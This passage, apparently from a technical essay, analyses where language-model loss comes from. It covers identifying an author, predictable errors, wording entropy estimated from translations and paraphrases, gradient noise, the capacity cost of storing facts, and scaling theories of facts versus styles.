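To find out which words identify an author, the researchers repeated the test with parts of the text masked. With only the content words left, such as nouns and verbs, the models still distinguished six of the eight authors reliably. With only function words, such as "the" and "of", they distinguished five, and with only the part of speech of each word, three. So both subject matter and style help predict an author's text. However, the test compares each author's model with models of other authors. A general model given the previous thousand tokens might already have most of this advantage.

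### Recognizing one person among millions

The strongest current models can often identify a writer from a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. On new Reddit comments, it identified the right account 31% of the time. This rate was 69% for users with over 500 posts in the same forum in the past year and 2% for users with none.

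The conference result gives a rough estimate of how many bits of information a review contains about its author. If all 3,342 reviewers were equally likely to have written a given review, the uncertainty about its author would be 11.7 bits. Once Fable 5.2 has given its answer, at most about 1 bit of uncertainty remains about whether the answer is right. In the 45% of cases where it is wrong, identifying the author among the other reviewers takes up to another 11.7 bits, which adds up to 5.2 bits when averaged over all reviews. A review must therefore contain at least 5.5 bits of information about its author on average.

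An ideal predictor that had learned these reviewers' habits would therefore save between 5.5 and 11.7 bits per review if it were told the reviewer's name, or 0.002 to 0.004 bits per byte for a 3,000-byte review. Even when authors are highly recognizable, a predictor that can recognize them from the text gains little from being told their names.

Desai and colleagues also tested how much the models rely on topic. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who work on the same problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when given the title and abstract instead. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it was right for 76%. The full text contains more detail about the work and more of the authors' style, so the increase isn't all due to style.

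When a model rephrased the reviews that some of the researchers had contributed themselves, keeping the content but disguising the style, accuracy in identifying the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. Rephrasing the language-processing papers lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 35% to 31%. Style therefore seems to matter much more for recognizing a reviewer than for recognizing a paper's authors, who can be identified from its content.

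Naming an author is a different task from predicting the next word, and these models can reason at length before they name one. When Fable 5.2 rated a Reddit account as very familiar, it named the author about 90% of the time, however much it reasoned. On accounts it rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. A base model can't reason like this before it predicts a token, so it may not be able to use everything it has learned about lesser-known writers.

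None of these studies measures what share of a frontier model's loss comes from not knowing the author. One way to find out would be to score new essays with a base model three times: with no preceding text, after another essay by the same author, and after an essay on the same subject by someone else. The difference between the last two scores would be closer to the author's effect than the difference between the first two. For well-known writers, any average reduction in loss above log₂ M would have to come from reducible loss.

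### Imitating a named writer

A model that has learned how someone writes should also be able to write like that person. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the intended account from at least one of two imitations for 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognized from real comments. It named none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had recognized. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the results don't show whether they would fool a person who knew the user.

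Imitating people who aren't well known is harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to write, but the models still struggled to reproduce the person's style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes conflicting results. Some imitations fool human readers. In one study it cites, GPT-4o's imitations failed to get past established authorship verification programs, while in another, more deliberate attacks with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time.

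These tests are weak evidence about loss, because chat models have had further training that changes how they write. If a base model's probabilities matched an author's exactly, text sampled from it would be indistinguishable from the author's own. A failed imitation shows that the chat model's writing differs from the author's, but the base model it came from may predict the author's text much better.

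### Predictable mistakes

When an author is wrong, training rewards a model for predicting the error, and a model that always predicts the correct version has a high loss on that text.

The easiest errors to predict are repeated misspellings. Suppose 4% of writers spell "definitely" as "definately" 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 1% of the time. An ideal predictor loses 4.45 bits on the first "definately" in a text. The probability that the writer has the habit is then 79%, so the predictor loses only 0.49 bits on the second and 0.16 on the third. A predictor that didn't learn from the earlier misspellings would lose 4.45 bits each time.

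A model can predict a repeated misspelling with little more than copying, but many habits extend to words the author hasn't used yet. A writer whose first language has no articles may leave out "the" before any noun. To predict these omissions, a model has to identify where "the" belongs and estimate how often this writer leaves it out.

Some mistakes come from following a wrong rule. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will answer 52 − 38 with 26 and 81 − 43 with 42. If a model has seen the first answer but still favors the correct answer to the second problem, 38, and gives 42 a probability of 1%, its loss on 42 is 6.6 bits. If it infers the pupil's rule from the first answer and gives 42 a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.15 bits. This requires inferring a faulty procedure from one example and applying it to new numbers, which is harder than plain subtraction.

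A false belief can also lead an author to make other mistakes. A travel writer who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may also put the country's parliament there. To predict this, a model has to combine the writer's mistake with a true belief the writer probably shares, that parliaments usually meet in capitals. It has to keep the mistake separate from its own information about Australia, because the next author will probably put the parliament in Canberra. Beliefs that many people share are easier to model, since a model can learn them from other texts and needs only a sign that this writer holds them.

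An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that a fairly small model connects accuracy with the source of a text. They put different web addresses before questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model got 60.9% right with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. It got 54.7% without an address, so most of the difference came from the trivia site. The model had the same knowledge in every case. But the trivia address may also have made a quiz format seem more likely, so the result doesn't prove that the model was predicting other people's errors.

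Desai and colleagues give some evidence of how models use such habits to identify people. When Fable 5.2 explained how it recognized one reviewer of a scientific paper, it cited British spelling with "faintly non-native syntax" and the reviewer's specialty. But a model's explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Recognizing a habit in a finished text is also easier than predicting where it will appear next.

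None of these studies measures how much of the loss comes from predictable mistakes. If one word in 200 contained such a mistake, and a model could use the author's earlier text to reduce its loss on each by 4 bits, the average loss would fall by 0.02 bits per word, or about 0.003 bits per byte. This is about a seventh of the 0.024 bits per byte between DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss and the best-fitting floor. But strong models probably predict many repeated errors already, and edited text contains far fewer of them than forum posts.

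## How much uncertainty remains when the meaning is fixed

Wording entropy, the uncertainty left once the meaning is fixed, is hard to measure in most text because the words are the only evidence of what the writer meant. Measuring it requires a text, such as a translation, whose content is also available from another source.

*How Much Information Does a Human Translator Add to the Original?* (Zoph, Ghazvininejad and Knight, 2015) shows eleven human translations of one Chinese sentence. One is "At least 12 people were killed in the battle last week", another is "Last week's fight took at least 12 lives", and no two are the same. If there had been only 22 equally likely versions, eleven translators would all have chosen different ones only about one time in twenty. The uncertainty about the wording was therefore probably at least log₂ 22, or 4.5 bits, for a sentence of about 55 characters.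 With a million equally likely versions, it would be 20 bits. The 4.5-bit estimate doesn't depend on a language model, but the paper uses this sentence to illustrate how much translations vary, so it may not be typical.

### The loss that a source sentence removes

A translation model predicts each token from the source sentence and the translation so far. Without the source, a model has to allow for other concepts at every word. With it, as *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a multilingual vocabulary test, points out, the model may still expect a different formulation. The translation model's loss therefore approximates the cost of wording. An ordinary language model has a higher loss on the same text, and the difference approximates the cost of content. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, call this difference cross-mutual information:

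XMI(S → T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S)

S is the source sentence and T is its translation. H_LM(T) is the language model's loss on T alone, and H_MT(T | S) is the translation model's loss on T given S.

Bugliarello and colleagues used proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, with 190,733 sentences for training and 2,000 for testing. The language model had a loss of 154.2 bits per sentence on the English test sentences. Models translating into English from the other 20 languages had an average loss of 57.3 bits, so access to the source sentence reduced the loss by 96.9 bits and left 37% of it. For translation from English, the average loss fell from 159.6 to 57.5 bits, leaving 36%.

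Zoph and colleagues had people play Shannon's guessing game on the Spanish and English versions of the same proceedings. Four bilinguals working together guessed a 502-character English passage one character at a time, with the Spanish text and a Google translation to help. Others guessed the same passage from the English alone. Zoph and colleagues also wrote a compression program that could use the Spanish text.

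| Predictor of the English text | Without the source | With the source | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression program, from Spanish | 1.32 bits per byte | 0.95 | 72% |
| People, from Spanish | 1.61 bits per byte | 0.51 | 32% |
| Neural models, from Spanish | 154.2 bits per sentence | 50.4 | 33% |
| Neural models, average of 20 languages | 154.2 bits per sentence | 57.3 | 37% |

The program's 72% mostly reflects its translation methods, which dated from about 1996. The 32% for people comes from a passage only a few sentences long. People's loss without the source is also probably too high, because people predict text poorly, as the earlier experiments with web text showed. Dividing their 0.51 with the source by the program's 1.32 without it gives 39%. A follow-up, *Humans Outperform Machines at the Bilingual Shannon Game* (Ghazvininejad and Knight, 2016), again used people's guesses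 to bound the information a translator adds. As its title indicates, people who had the source did better than the programs of the time.

### Why about a third is only a rough estimate

The translation model's loss includes both the entropy of the wording and the model's own errors. The language model also makes errors, so XMI equals the true mutual information plus the language model's divergence minus the translation model's. True mutual information is the same in both directions, but XMI averages 102.1 bits when translating from English and 96.9 when translating into it. Model error must account for this gap of about 5 bits, but the gap doesn't reflect errors that are equal in both directions.

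The loss also depends on the source language. For the same English sentences, it was 48.1 bits when the source was Romanian and 67.7 when it was Dutch. The versions are supposed to have the same content, so the uncertainty about how to word it in English shouldn't differ by 20 bits. Some of the gap probably comes from weaker models for some languages, and some from looser translations.

The English sentences in Zoph and colleagues' larger corpus average about 150 bytes. If the test sentences were about that long, a loss of 57.3 bits per sentence would be 0.38 bits per byte, four fifths of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on web pages from 2026. Uncertainty about wording might account for that much, but the models were trained on fewer than 200,000 sentences, so some of their loss must be error that a stronger model would avoid.

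The missing context has the opposite effect and lowers wording's share of the loss. Bugliarello and colleagues' language model predicted each sentence without seeing the rest of the speech, from which it could have predicted much of the subject matter. The translation model already had the subject matter from the source. A language model with a long context therefore loses fewer bits on content, so wording makes up a larger share of its total loss.

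Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, worked with over 10,000 times as much training text, about 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences. They fitted a scaling law with separate terms for the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source, and the decoder, which predicts the translation:

L = α × n_e^(−p_e) × n_d^(−p_d) + L∞

Here n_e and n_d are the sizes of the two parts relative to a baseline model, and α, p_e, p_d and the floor L∞ are fitted. L∞ estimates the loss that remains when the model has the source and makes no errors. This is close to a measure of wording entropy, but it has the same weaknesses as other fitted floors.

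In the fits, the model size needed to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 per token on every test set also depended on which side of the pair was the translation. A model 2.5 times as large as the baseline was enough when the text to predict was the translation, but it had to be 11 times as large when the text to predict was original writing and the source was the translation. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang, 2019) describes translations as simpler, more standardized and more explicit than original texts, with traces of the source language. Their wording is therefore probably easier to predict than that of original writing, which is most of what language models have to predict.

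Machine-translated text is the extreme case. Ghorbani and colleagues had one model translate English documents into German and trained other models on the translations. Even the smallest of these models reached a loss of about 0.16, though they seemed to overfit. If a program always translates a sentence the same way, its output has no wording entropy, since the source determines every word. Wording entropy therefore depends on who is writing, even when the content is the same. Parliamentary speeches are full of stock phrases, and freer wording may partly explain models' higher loss on poetry.

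A source sentence conveys style as well as content. An angry speech usually stays angry in translation, and long sentences tend to stay long, so some of the 96.9 bits that knowing the source saves are information about the author. But the 57.3 bits that remain include the translator's habits, such as preferring "I should like to" to "I would like to", which a predictor could learn from other translations by the same person.

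Current models can provide both losses without separate training. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) measured both with Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each translation once after five example pairs and the source sentence, and once after only the target-language half of the same examples. The difference in log probability measures how much the source helped. For the base versions of Gemma and Ministral, this difference correlated at about 0.96 with a standard score of translation quality. For the chat versions of the three models, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.83. Al Ali and colleagues designed the measure to compare language pairs within one model and caution that its values may vary between models, so it doesn't provide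 an updated estimate of how much loss comes from wording.

### A paraphrase in place of the source

A paraphrase in the same language can also supply the content. *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (Sivan and Tsodyks, 2024) used 20 true stories that people had told the linguist William Labov. GPT-4 paraphrased each story clause by clause. The study then measured Llama 3.1 70B's loss on each original, first alone and then after the paraphrase and a note that both texts told the same story.

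One clause is "And going down the third time I caught cramps", and its paraphrase is "On the third round, I was hit with cramps". Llama's loss on the original clause was 38.3 bits without the paraphrase and 24.4 bits with it, so the content accounts for 13.9 bits. Across all 1,132 clauses, the average loss was about 40 bits without the paraphrase and 20 with it. A clause averages about 45 characters, so wording accounts for about 0.44 bits per character, half the total loss.

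This half includes some of the author's style. The storytellers spoke in dialect, with false starts and phrases like "we was doing", while GPT-4's version is formal ("we were engaged in"). The paraphrase doesn't show how the person talks, so Llama has to infer that from the earlier clauses. The paraphrase can also get the content wrong. GPT-4 mistook the swimming race in the story about the cramps for a running race. On the other hand, a paraphrase that repeats a word like "cramps" provides some of the wording as well as the meaning.

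Sivan and Tsodyks tested the method on 23 clauses whose content people could guess in one try from the story so far. The paraphrase should save almost no bits on these clauses. It saved few on most of them but 10 to 12 bits on three, so the split can be far off for a single clause. The average is more reliable. A second paraphrase gave similar results, and so did other models, including base models. The check on base models matters because the main results come from a chat version of Llama, and chat training can distort a model's probabilities.

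*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, raises the more basic problem that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. One of the eleven translations, for example, says that the fighting took the lives of twelve people and leaves out "at least". A "battle" also suggests something larger than a "fight". These methods therefore count some small differences in content as differences in wording.

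An image fixes the content less completely. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) compares models' loss on text about images with and without the image. Some words remained hard to predict even with the image, such as "sleeping", for an action the picture doesn't clearly show, and "bad", a judgment. This uncertainty is about what the writer will choose to say rather than how they will word it.

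Another way to separate meaning from form is to add up the probabilities of all the sentences that mean the same thing. Suppose a model asked when a bridge opened answers "1931" 40% of the time, "In 1931" 40% of the time and "1932" 20% of the time. The entropy of these answers is 1.522 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives 80% for 1931 and 20% for 1932, with an entropy of 0.722 bits. This lower figure is called the semantic entropy, and the other 0.8 bits concern only the form of the answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar applied this method to question answering with ten sampled answers. Sivan and Tsodyks cite that work but didn't use the method for their stories because a clause has too many possible paraphrases to add up.

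### Typos, random strings and synonyms

Some of the loss would remain even for a predictor that knew everything recorded about the world and had read everything else the author ever wrote. For example, it could not foresee accidental typos, as opposed to errors typical of the author. If each word had 100 equally likely typos and took up six bytes, a writer who mistypes one word in 50 would add about 0.05 bits per byte to the loss. A careful writer who mistypes one word in 1,000 would add about 0.003, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on web pages.

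Random strings are rarer, but each one adds far more to the loss. If one web page in ten contained a 128-bit access key like the one described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's average loss on pages of 3,000 characters would rise by nearly 1%. Their share of the loss depends heavily on the kind of text and is probably much higher in server logs than in essays.

These rates for typos and keys are assumptions, but the eleven translations give a small sample of real choices between synonyms. Seven translators wrote "fighting", three "battle" and one "fight", which is 1.2 bits of uncertainty. To describe the deaths, four used "killed", four used "died", two wrote that the fighting took lives, and one wrote that people lost their lives. This adds 1.8 bits if the two choices are independent. Together, the two choices contribute about 0.06 bits per character of the sentence, far more than a careful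 writer's typos do. Knowing each translator's habits might reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but knowing more about the battle would reduce it very little, since all eleven translators had the same information.

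## Where the next reduction in loss comes from

By the best-fitting floor, about 95% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on fresh web pages is entropy. Training can still teach such a model missing facts, because a high floor makes the training signal for them noisier but not weaker. What a model learns next depends on how often each missing piece of knowledge would help, how much it would lower the loss each time, and how much of the model's capacity it would take up.

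### Entropy has no gradient

Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Changing the parameters can't change the entropy of the text, so the average gradient is the gradient of the divergence alone.

This is easiest to follow at the model's output, where the network gives every token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If token w comes next, the training step pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − q(w). If another token comes next, it pushes the score down in proportion to q(w). The average push is therefore p(w) − q(w), the true probability minus the model's. With the earlier 70/30 odds, the pushes on the first word's score are:

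| Model's probability | First word comes | Second word comes | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 70% | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

When a fact allows only one word and the model gives that word 80%, the push is 0.2 every time. The average push in the first row is also 0.2, although the entropy is 0.881 bits for that choice between two words and zero for the fact. Adding a coin flip to the end of every sentence in the training text would raise the floor by one bit per sentence, but the average push toward the name of Burkina Faso's capital would stay the same each time the question came up.

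### Unpredictable words add noise

The effect of a weak clue is hard to distinguish from noise because individual examples push the model in different directions. Suppose a clue in the context raises the probability of "big" over "large" from 50% to 51%. If the model hasn't learned the clue, each example gives a push of 0.5 toward one word or the other, and the average is a push of only 0.01 toward "big". Averaged over n examples, the random part is typically about 0.5/√n, so it takes 2,500 examples to bring it down to 0.01. When the model gives a fact a probability of 50%, every example pushes toward the fact, so the direction is clear from the first example.

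Learning the clue would reduce the loss by only 0.0002 nats per use. In general, a weak clue that reduces the loss by d nats per use needs about 1/(2d) uses before its signal is as large as the noise. Training averages gradients over large batches of text, which helps with clues that come up often. But a clue that is both weak and rare may not appear enough times in the whole corpus for the model to learn it.

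Noise also limits how large the training steps can be. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss to a landscape in which a river runs slowly downhill between steep hillsides. In a test on an artificial language, cities with nearly fixed names attached to them corresponded to the river, and cities with many possible names corresponded to the hillsides. One reason is that the loss curves most sharply where the odds are even. With two possible words, its curvature with respect to the score is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives one of them. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure.

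*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) puts the same picture into a formula with two directions:

loss = c(y) + ½ × a(y) × x²

Here y is the position along the river and x the distance from its bed. Large steps make faster progress in y but keep x bouncing from side to side, which adds to the loss. Developers therefore train with large steps for most of the run and shrink them at the end. In the artificial language, the loss stayed high while the steps were large and fell sharply once they shrank. So some of a half-trained model's excess loss comes from this bouncing, and smaller steps remove it without the model having to see any new fact or author.

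Models seem to improve more slowly on unpredictable words. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by entropy and found that, as Pythia models got larger, disagreement between models trained from different seeds shrank more slowly on high-entropy tokens. Noise may be part of the reason, but predicting these tokens may also depend on rarer knowledge.

### What doubling a large model saves

The gain from more training can be read off the scaling law without its floor, because E cancels when one predicted loss is subtracted from another. For the earlier example with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the two Chinchilla fits predict these savings in nats per token:

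| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the parameters | 0.0097 | 0.0095 |
| Doubling the training tokens | 0.0148 | 0.0071 |
| Doubling both | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The floors of these fits differ by 0.127 nats, but their predicted reductions in loss differ by only 0.008 nats. The fits differ mainly in the effect of data and hardly at all in the effect of size.

Doubling both model size and training data takes about four times as much computation and lowers the total loss by only about 1%, but that is roughly a fifth of the reducible loss in either fit. The reduction of 0.017 nats per token adds up to 17 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the larger model gives a typical document of that length over ten million times the probability that the smaller model does.

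### The price of a fact and the price of a habit

A single rare fact can supply only a tiny part of a reduction of 0.017 or 0.025 nats. If a fact comes up once in a billion tokens, and knowing it raises the probability of the right name from 0.7% to nearly 100%, the model saves 5 nats each time, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats per token averaged over all the text. A habit of style that saves an average of 0.001 nats per token, for example by saving half a nat on one token in 500, reduces the loss as much as 200,000 such facts.

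On these prices, the next doubling could come from about 17 to 25 such habits, or from 3.3 to 4.9 million such facts.

A strong model has probably already learned the most valuable habits of style, even though habits seem to offer a larger reduction in loss than facts. Its reducible loss is 0.130 nats in the original fit and 0.076 in the refit, so it can be missing at most 130 or 76 separate habits that would each reduce loss by 0.001 nats. A difference like British and American spelling shows up in so much text that even small models can learn it. The habits still to be learned must mostly be narrower, such as the conventions of one forum or the phrasing of one columnist, and learning each would reduce the average loss over all text by far less than 0.001 nats. Rare facts should therefore be compared with rare habits rather than common ones.

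### Bits stored per parameter

Knowledge also takes up space in the model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much space by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together carry about 47 bits. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in varying sentences stored about 2 bits per parameter, or roughly 23 parameters per person. With 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

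Other tests give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the models memorized about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, and describes its measurements as amounts the models achieved rather than upper limits.

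A fact that saves 5 nats, or 7.2 bits, needs about 4 parameters at 2 bits each, or between 2 and 9 across the range of estimates. The 4.9 million facts that would match the next doubling would therefore take up about 18 million parameters, while the doubled model has 400 billion new ones. The original model already had ample room for millions of facts used once per billion tokens, so the missing facts must mostly be rarer than that, or harder to learn than the biographies.

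Facts are probably harder to learn from real training text, which isn't a clean list of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures. The reduction was only a factor of 2 when every useful passage began with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia. So recognizing where a text comes from can help a model store facts, which is another case in which knowledge of the author and knowledge of the world are more useful together.

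### When a fact is worth its space

A model with limited capacity has to leave something out, and training favors whatever lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare this to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. They mixed invented biographies into web text in varying proportions. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%.

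More training barely helped below that threshold. With a share of 20%, the small model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The researchers found the same kind of threshold when they replaced the biographies with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line, so the threshold applies to a skill as well as to facts.

The scaling law gives a rough price for the space. By its size term, one more parameter lowers the loss by

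a × A/N^(a+1)

nats per token. A fact stored at 2 bits per parameter saves 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, per parameter every time it comes up. Dividing 1.39 by the price gives the longest gap between uses, in tokens, at which storing the fact still pays. For a 70-million-parameter model, the original Chinchilla constants put this gap at about 330 million tokens. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, the threshold lay at around one appearance per 110 million tokens. The estimate is too generous by a factor of three, which is close for constants that come from a different mixture of text.

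For the 400-billion-parameter model, the gap is about 35 trillion tokens, more than twice the size of its training set. Even at a twentieth of a bit per parameter, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's test with junk text, a fact would be worth storing if it appeared 17 times in the 15 trillion training tokens. If this calculation is even roughly right, a model of this size probably fails to learn rare facts because they appear too few times in its training data, rather than because it lacks space.

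*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) provides evidence against this conclusion. It tested recall of facts that a model can't work out, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of total parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within measurement error. If exposure were the limit, newer models should have done better, provided their developers trained them on more text.

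To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filter creates part of the regularity, because it makes accuracy follow size more closely. The result could also be compatible with the calculation if larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact. Size would then help by speeding up learning rather than by adding capacity.

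Li's finding is also relevant to why models of a given size keep getting better at predicting text. If newer models recall no more rare facts than older ones of the same size, the improvement must come from something else, such as better use of the context. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-Base fits this pattern, since it predicts text better than a larger predecessor but answers fewer trivia questions.

### A theory in which facts come last

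*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains what a language model learns late with a theory called the Syntax-Knowledge model. In this theory, every sentence expresses one piece of knowledge through one of a fixed number of sentence patterns, called syntax. A fixed list of numbers describes the patterns completely, but new pieces of knowledge keep appearing without limit as the corpus grows.

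The theory models knowledge as generated by a process that probability theorists describe as a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each table is a piece of knowledge, and each customer is a sentence that uses it. If K tables are occupied and table k has N_k customers, customer n joins table k with probability (N_k − α)/(n − 1 + β) and starts a new table with probability (β + αK)/(n − 1 + β). Tables with more customers are more likely to get the next one, so a few pieces of knowledge become very common and most stay rare. The constant α, between 0 and 1, controls how often new pieces appear.

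With N training sentences, the ideal learner's average loss above the entropy is at most about

C_knw/N^(1−α) + C_syn/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. N here counts training data, not parameters. Both rates have a simple explanation. The syntax has a fixed total cost, which the learner pays once and which N sentences share. The number of different facts among N sentences grows as N^α, and the learner pays for each new one, so the cost per sentence is N^α/N.

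Pan and colleagues estimate from losses on FineWeb-Edu that the frequency of knowledge falls as a power of its rank, with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5, so α is between 0.67 and 0.74. Doubling the data would then halve the syntax term but reduce the knowledge term by only 16% to 21%. With α = 0.7, a thousand times as much data would reduce the syntax term to 0.1% of its original value and the knowledge term to 13%. Even if syntax caused most of the excess loss at first, knowledge would then account for nearly all of what remained.

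To study the effect of model size, Pan and colleagues give an ideal learner a limited memory of C bits and work out how best to divide it among facts. Common facts get most of the memory, and facts below a certain frequency get none, however many times they appear in training. The excess loss falls as C^(1−1/α).

Researchers trained language models of different sizes on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. They divided the people into four groups by frequency and measured the loss on the words that state facts. As the models grew, the loss fell first for the most common group and later for the rarer ones. A model of 7.2 million parameters consistently failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made through the data. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical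 size and then dropped abruptly.

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu showed a similar cutoff on PopQA, a quiz on little-known facts. The smaller models failed on the rarer facts, and larger ones got more of them right. Pan and colleagues judged rarity by the popularity of whatever the answer named, rather than by counting how often each fact appeared in training. Still, the result supports their claim about the order in which models learn facts.

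### Styles may have a long tail too

The theory doesn't show that the last gains on real text come from facts, because it builds that conclusion into its assumptions. It assumes that knowledge has an endless supply of rare items and that everything else is a fixed list. A model soon learns everything on a fixed list, so the remaining loss comes from whatever keeps producing new items.

Styles plausibly keep producing new items. A larger corpus contains more dialects, professions, forums and individual writers, a few of them very common and most of them rare. If new styles appear the way new facts do, with a constant σ in place of α, the formula has a third term:

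C_knw/N^(1−α) + C_style/N^(1−σ) + C_syn/N

The term with the larger constant falls more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two. With α = 0.7 and σ = 0.8, a thousand times as much data leaves 13% of the knowledge term and 25% of the style term. If the values were swapped, the knowledge term would eventually be larger. Pan and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish these cases, because the biographies have no authors and the researchers measured loss by frequency only on words that state facts.

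The fit to FineWeb-Edu doesn't settle it either. It gives 1 − α between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 in the two Chinchilla fits. But Pan and colleagues got their estimate by comparing how fast the loss falls on real text and on their artificial data. The estimate describes the tail of everything that models learn from real text, which they interpret as knowledge.

The theory treats the choice between phrasings of the same fact as purely random, so it counts an author's phrasing habits as part of the irreducible loss, even though a model could learn them from her other texts.

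Learning a rare author's habits can reduce loss as much as learning a rare fact. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents by one blogger, and a model that has learned her habits saves 10 bits on each. It saves 10,000 bits in total, or about 6,900 nats, which is about the same as it would save by learning a fact that comes up 1,400 times and saves 5 nats each time. Her habits may take more room to store, perhaps 100 bits compared with about 7 for the fact, but by the earlier estimate a 400-billion-parameter model has enough room for either.

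There is some evidence that models learn authors in order of frequency, as they do facts. The frontier model that Desai and colleagues tested on Reddit comments recognized frequent posters far more often than other users. This is consistent with a long tail of authors, although recognizing a writer isn't the same as predicting her next word better.

Rare facts and rare styles also often appear in the same text. The supporters of a small football club have nicknames for their players, and predicting these takes knowledge of the club and of how its supporters write. A model could learn both from the same few hundred posts.

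### Facts and skills in one queue

An earlier theory of the same kind avoids the assumption that the tail consists of facts. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other skill. Training picks up the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(1+s), and each one saves the same amount per use, then a model that has learned the first n has

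loss = floor + constant × n^(−s)

The loss above the floor is the sum of the reductions in loss a model would get from the quanta it hasn't learned. That sum falls as n^(−s), where n is the number of quanta it has learned. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, this loss falls with model size at the same rate. The predicted exponent for data is smaller, s/(1 + s), because rarer quanta take proportionally more text to find.

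Michaud and colleagues produced a power-law loss curve with an artificial task that involves no facts. They trained small networks on 500 kinds of puzzle, some of which came up much more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks learned each kind fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as a smooth power law. A power law in a language model's loss is therefore equally compatible with a long tail of facts, skills or ways of writing.

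The floor also affects how long a tail the theory implies. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent s of 0.083 on Pythia models, apparently without subtracting a floor from the loss. Hoffmann's formula, which includes a floor, gives 0.34 for model size. With s = 0.34, frequency is proportional to rank to the power −1.34, close to Pan and colleagues' range, and halving the excess loss takes about 8 times as many quanta. With s = 0.083, it takes over 4,000 times as many, so the tail would be far longer. Fitting a floor that is too low could therefore make useful rare knowledge seem much more plentiful than it is.

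The predicted relationship between the exponents for size and data holds only roughly. The original fit has an exponent of 0.34 for size, which predicts 0.25 for data, but the fitted data exponent is 0.28. The refit has 0.35 for size, which predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps, and proposes an alternative in which the exponents for steps and size are equal.

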